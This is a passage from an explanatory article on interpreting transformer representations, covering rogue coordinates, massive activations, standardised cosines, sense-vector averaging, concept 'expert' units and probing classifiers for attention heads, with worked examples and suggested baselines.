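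They then removed the coordinates with the largest contributions and recalculated every cosine. The table shows how much of the variation in the original cosines the new ones explain. The figures for the four transformers come from the final layer. Word2Vec and GloVe are older methods that give each word one fixed vector.

| Representation | One coordinate removed | Three removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 82% | 23% |
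| BERT | 21% | 21% |
| RoBERTa | 57% | 30% |
| XLNet | 3% | 2% |
| Word2Vec | 99.8% | 99% |
| GloVe | 99% | 95% |

In XLNet, removing one coordinate out of 768 almost completely changes which pairs of tokens look similar. Coordinates with this much influence, called rogue coordinates, responded mostly to full stops and to the first position in the text. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, pairs of tokens in first position had an average cosine similarity above 0.99, compared with 0.62 for pairs of tokens elsewhere. These cosines therefore partly measure position and can't be read simply as similarity of meaning.

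To test whether the models depend on the "rogue" coordinates that dominate the cosine, Timkey and van Schijndel set one coordinate at a time to zero in the last four layers and measured the change in 10,000 predictions. In GPT-2 and XLNet, zeroing the rogue coordinates changed the predictions very little. This is fairly convincing, because zeroing a coordinate that averages 180 is a drastic change. One possible explanation is that the coordinate adds about the same amount to every logit, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. But the gap between influence on the cosine and influence on the output was smaller in BERT, and zeroing a rogue coordinate often changed the predictions more than zeroing an ordinary one. Rogue coordinates can therefore still be useful, even though they affect the cosine far more than the output. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026)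 cites later evidence that outlier coordinates in the last layer help models predict frequent tokens.

A simple correction is to standardise each coordinate before comparing vectors:

new value = (value − coordinate's mean) / coordinate's standard deviation

Standardising a coordinate, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, turns one that switches between 100 and −100 into one that switches between 1 and −1, so it has no more weight than any other. Timkey and van Schijndel compared cosines with human ratings of word similarity from four datasets. Standardising improved the match in every model, at every layer except the early layers of BERT. After standardising, later layers matched the ratings at least as well as the middle ones, although earlier studies had concluded that the final layers lose much of a word's meaning. Subtracting the mean alone was not enough in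 the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the few coordinates that dominate the cosine also vary a lot.

Standardising has drawbacks too. It gives full weight to coordinates that barely vary, and these may contain mostly noise. A standardised cosine also depends on the choice of axes, unlike an ordinary one.

### Massive activations

Recent research has focused on massive activations, which are extreme values in a few coordinates at a few tokens, usually the first token or a punctuation mark. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces the observation back to Timkey and van Schijndel's work on GPT-2. Massive activations and rogue coordinates overlap but are not identical. In the final layer, XLNet's rogue coordinate was large on average over all tokens, while massive activations affect few tokens and disappear before the output.

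Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, followed these values through several Llama and Qwen models. Qwen3 8B has 72 blocks, counting attention and MLP blocks separately. Block 14 adds the extreme values, the residual stream carries them forward, and blocks 70 and 72 cancel them by adding similar values with the opposite sign. In Llama 2 7B, the amount that the responsible MLP block adds to an affected coordinate *k* is roughly

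*λ*ₖ × (*s* · *h*)²

where *h* is the block's input and *s* is a direction that is nearly the same for all the affected coordinates. The few tokens whose vectors line up with *s* therefore get extreme values in all these coordinates at once, and in nearly constant proportions.

The model rescales the stream before each block, which makes an extreme value nearly constant. Suppose one coordinate is 1,000 and the other 767 have a variance of 1. Rescaling the vector to a length of √768 reduces the large coordinate to about 27.7 and the others to a typical size of 0.03. The next block then receives almost the same vector regardless of the text. Sun and colleagues describe this as an implicit parameter, a fixed quantity that the model can use like one of its weights. Attention heads that have little to copy can use it to identify a token to place their attention on, called an attention sink.

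The reason models learn massive activations is less clear. According to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), work from 2024 found that they do not form when attention has its own learnable bias terms, which suggests that they substitute for those terms. A competing explanation is that they regulate training. Rescaling divides a vector by its size, so a very large vector also shrinks the gradient that passes back through this step. When researchers reduced the gradient in another way, the massive activations shrank but the attention sinks remained.

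Sun and colleagues likewise suppressed massive activations by changing how the model rescales the residual stream, and kept the sinks. The models predicted text as well as before, so neither phenomenon seems necessary for good performance. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) instead gave models of 160 and 290 million parameters a separate, protected channel for their answers, and the outlier formed again inside that channel. This is compatible with the other result, but shows that relieving the residual stream of one of its functions is not enough to remove the outliers.

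A model that can learn to work without large values may still depend on them once it has learned to use them. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* describes earlier work on compressing models by storing numbers in eight bits. In large OPT and BLOOM models, this avoided loss only if the outlier coordinates were kept at higher precision. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) describes massive activations as largely unaffected by the content of the input. A coordinate can therefore be important to the model and still reveal almost nothing about how two texts differ.

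They also distort averages over tokens. Suppose a researcher represents a 20-token sentence by the average of its token vectors in a middle layer. The first token has a value of 1,000 in one coordinate, and everything else has a variance of 1. The average is about 50 in that coordinate and has a variance of only 1/20 in the other 767. Two unrelated sentences would have a cosine of

2,500 / (2,500 + 767/20) = 0.985

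Leaving out the first token would remove most of this similarity.

### The best sense and the average sense

Averaging can also hide a component that has no unusual values, because the other components measure something else. Skianis and colleagues compared the sense vectors of their Backpacks with human ratings of relatedness from WordSim-353. They calculated one correlation for the single best sense and another after averaging the cosines over all the senses.

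| Backpack | Best sense | Average over senses | Senses above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 16 senses | 0.70 | 0.67 | 6 of 16 |
| Ordinary, 64 senses | 0.72 | 0.58 | 8 of 64 |
| Differential, 16 senses | 0.73 | 0.69 | 9 of 16 |
| Differential, 64 senses | 0.74 | 0.68 | 37 of 64 |

The average does much worse than the best sense only in the ordinary Backpack with 64 senses, where an eighth of the senses have a correlation above 0.6. In the other three models, at least a third of the senses are above 0.6, and the gap between the average and the best sense is 0.03 to 0.06.

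How much the average hides also depends on what the remaining senses do. Imagine 64 senses whose cosines all vary equally, eight of which follow the ratings perfectly. If the other 56 vary independently, they mostly cancel, and the average still has a high correlation with the ratings:

8 / √(8² + 56) = 0.73

If the other 56 all follow the same unrelated property, such as how common the words are, they add up instead:

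8 / √(8² + 56²) = 0.14

So uninformative components do limited harm to an average unless they agree with one another.

The comparison in the table is somewhat unfair to the average, because Skianis and colleagues chose the best sense using the same word pairs on which they scored it. With 353 pairs, a correlation of about 0.65 has a standard error of roughly 0.03. If every sense had a true correlation of 0.65 and the errors were independent, the best of 16 senses would score about 0.70 by luck, and the best of 64 about 0.72. The ordinary Backpack has the same scores, so its apparent improvement from 16 to 64 senses could come entirely from having more senses to choose from.

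The true inflation is probably smaller, because the real senses differ and their errors are not independent, as they are tested on the same word pairs. It could explain the gap of 0.03 between the best sense and the average at 16 senses, but hardly the gap of 0.14 at 64. When Skianis and colleagues tested the original Backpack released by Hewitt and colleagues, they got correlations 0.02 to 0.07 higher than the published ones, which they attribute partly to choosing the best sense separately for each dataset.

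A held-out split removes the bias. The researcher chooses the best sense on half of the word pairs, then scores both that sense and the average on the other half. A sense that scored best by luck on the first half has no advantage on the second. Since half of WordSim-353 is only about 176 pairs, she should repeat this with many random splits and report the mean. She could also choose the sense on one dataset and test it on another.

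Some summaries use every sense without averaging them or selecting one. For example, the lowest cosine across all the senses is high only if two words are similar in every respect that the senses cover. This was the best measure for the original Backpack on SimLex-999, whose ratings concern similarity rather than relatedness, with a correlation of 0.54 in the published results and 0.57 in the later test.

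### Selected units against whole embeddings

In *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2025) make a stronger claim for looking at single components. They compared Pythia models with human ratings of how closely related two concepts are. For each concept, such as "cat", they used 400 generated sentences that contained it and 1,000 about other concepts. They then scored every unit in the attention and MLP layers by how well its activation alone separated the two sets.

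The score was average precision, which is 1 if all the "cat" sentences give higher activations than all the others. Units above a chosen threshold are the concept's "experts". The similarity of two concepts is the share of their experts that they have in common:

similarity = number of experts for both / number of experts for at least one

On 1,000 pairs of concepts, the method's correlation with human ratings was 0.70 for the model with 70 million parameters, 0.77 for the one with 1 billion and 0.79 for the one with 12 billion. Agreement among people was 0.84. The cosine between the words' vectors in the final layer never correlated with human ratings above 0.25. *ExpertLens* (2026), the published version of the study, reports that the method also beats sentence embeddings and the features of sparse autoencoders.

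The specialists' advantage over the whole vector cannot depend on discarding the other units. When Fedzechkina and colleagues skipped the selection and took the cosine between the scores of all the units, which is also an aggregate measure, the correlations were very similar. When they did select specialists, the loosest threshold, an average precision of 0.5, gave the best results. Random guessing would give 400/1,400, or 0.29, so many of the excluded units, those between 0.29 and 0.5, also respond somewhat more to the concept.

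Two other differences probably matter more. The expert method drew on 1,400 sentences for each concept, while the embedding came from a single word. The embedding comparison also used raw cosines in the final layer, where Timkey and van Schijndel found that a few coordinates can dominate. Average precision depends only on the order of a unit's activations, so, as with standardising, a unit with huge values gets no extra weight.

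A fairer embedding baseline would average each word's vector over the same 400 sentences, standardise the coordinates and try every layer. The generated sentences also need a baseline that counts the words two sets of sentences share, because a text about cats often mentions dogs. If this count predicted the human ratings equally well, we would learn little about the model from the result.

The selected units can show whether two concepts use the same components, which a single cosine cannot. In the 12-billion-parameter model, 42% of the experts common to "dog", "cat", "horse" and "cheetah" were also experts for "animal". The figure for "animal" was 0.6% when the researchers matched broader terms with random concepts, and 8% when they matched them with other complete groups, such as items of clothing. For "sport", the overlap was 76%, compared with 9% and 13% in the same two comparisons.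 These overlaps show what the units respond to, but the researchers did not activate or remove the shared units, so it is unknown whether the model uses them to treat dogs as animals.

### Many heads together

Sometimes single components reveal less than the group. In *Decoding Probing*, He, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether attention patterns in GPT-2 XL distinguish grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, such as "The cats annoy Tim" from "The cats annoys Tim". They trained one linear classifier on a single head's attention weights for each sentence, and another on the weights of all 20 heads that they counted in a layer, joined into one list.

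Most single heads had an F1 score below 0.8, while the combined heads scored above 0.9. He and colleagues conclude that a full representation of grammar emerges only when the heads are combined. The researchers tested only where heads attend, not what they output. This may be why scores were lower for word forms than for syntax, since a head can attend to the right noun whether or not the verb agrees with it.

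Joining components is very different from averaging them, because joining keeps each one's values separate. Suppose two heads each give one number per sentence. Both numbers depend on the sentence's length, which contributes an amount *n* with a standard deviation of 3. In grammatical sentences, the first head's number is also 1 higher and the second's is 1 lower, and in ungrammatical sentences it is the reverse:

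| | Head A | Head B | Average | Difference (A − B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical | *n* + 1 | *n* − 1 | *n* | 2 |
| Ungrammatical | *n* − 1 | *n* + 1 | *n* | −2 |

A classifier given only one head's number would label about 63% of sentences correctly. The average of the two numbers contains no information about grammar, but a linear classifier that receives both can subtract one from the other and label every sentence correctly.

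The joined heads may score higher only because the classifier adds up weak clues, as the probe for academic subjects does, and not because the heads work together like this. Four independent heads that each classify 75% of sentences correctly would reach 91% together, and 20 would reach 99.9%. A joined score a little above 0.9 would therefore be compatible with heads that mostly duplicate one another. Adding heads one at a time until the score stops rising would show how many are necessary.

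More inputs also give the classifier more ways to fit chance patterns in the data. He and colleagues always tested it on sentences it had not seen, which rules out simple memorisation, but sentences in the benchmark share much of their vocabulary. They left out 26 of the 67 tasks because a classifier using only averaged GloVe vectors, which ignore word order, already scored above 0.9. Training the larger classifier on random labels would show how much it can memorise. Averaging the 20 sets of attention weights would be another useful comparison, because the average would give the classifier only as many inputs as one head does. If the average did as well as the joined heads, keeping the heads separate would add nothing.

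The study's own averaging may also hide differences between heads. It ranks heads by number and reports that heads 8 and 16 do consistently well. But a head's number has no meaning across layers, so the score for "head 8" seems to combine 48 unrelated heads, one from each layer.

### Choosing a summary

The right summary depends on the question, and each one needs a baseline that shares its advantages:

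| Question | Suitable summary | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Are two whole representations similar? | Cosine after standardising each coordinate | Unrelated pairs, and the same cosine without the largest coordinates |
| Does any single component follow a property? | Best component, chosen and scored on different data | Best of equally many random directions, chosen the same way |
| How many components follow it? | Distribution of scores over all components | The same distribution with shuffled labels |
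| Is the property decodable from the group? | Classifier on all components joined | Random labels, and an untrained model with as many inputs |
| Do the components hold different information? | Joined components compared with single ones | The average of the components |
| Does the output depend on them? | Ablation, singly and in groups because of self-repair | Equally many random components with values of similar size |
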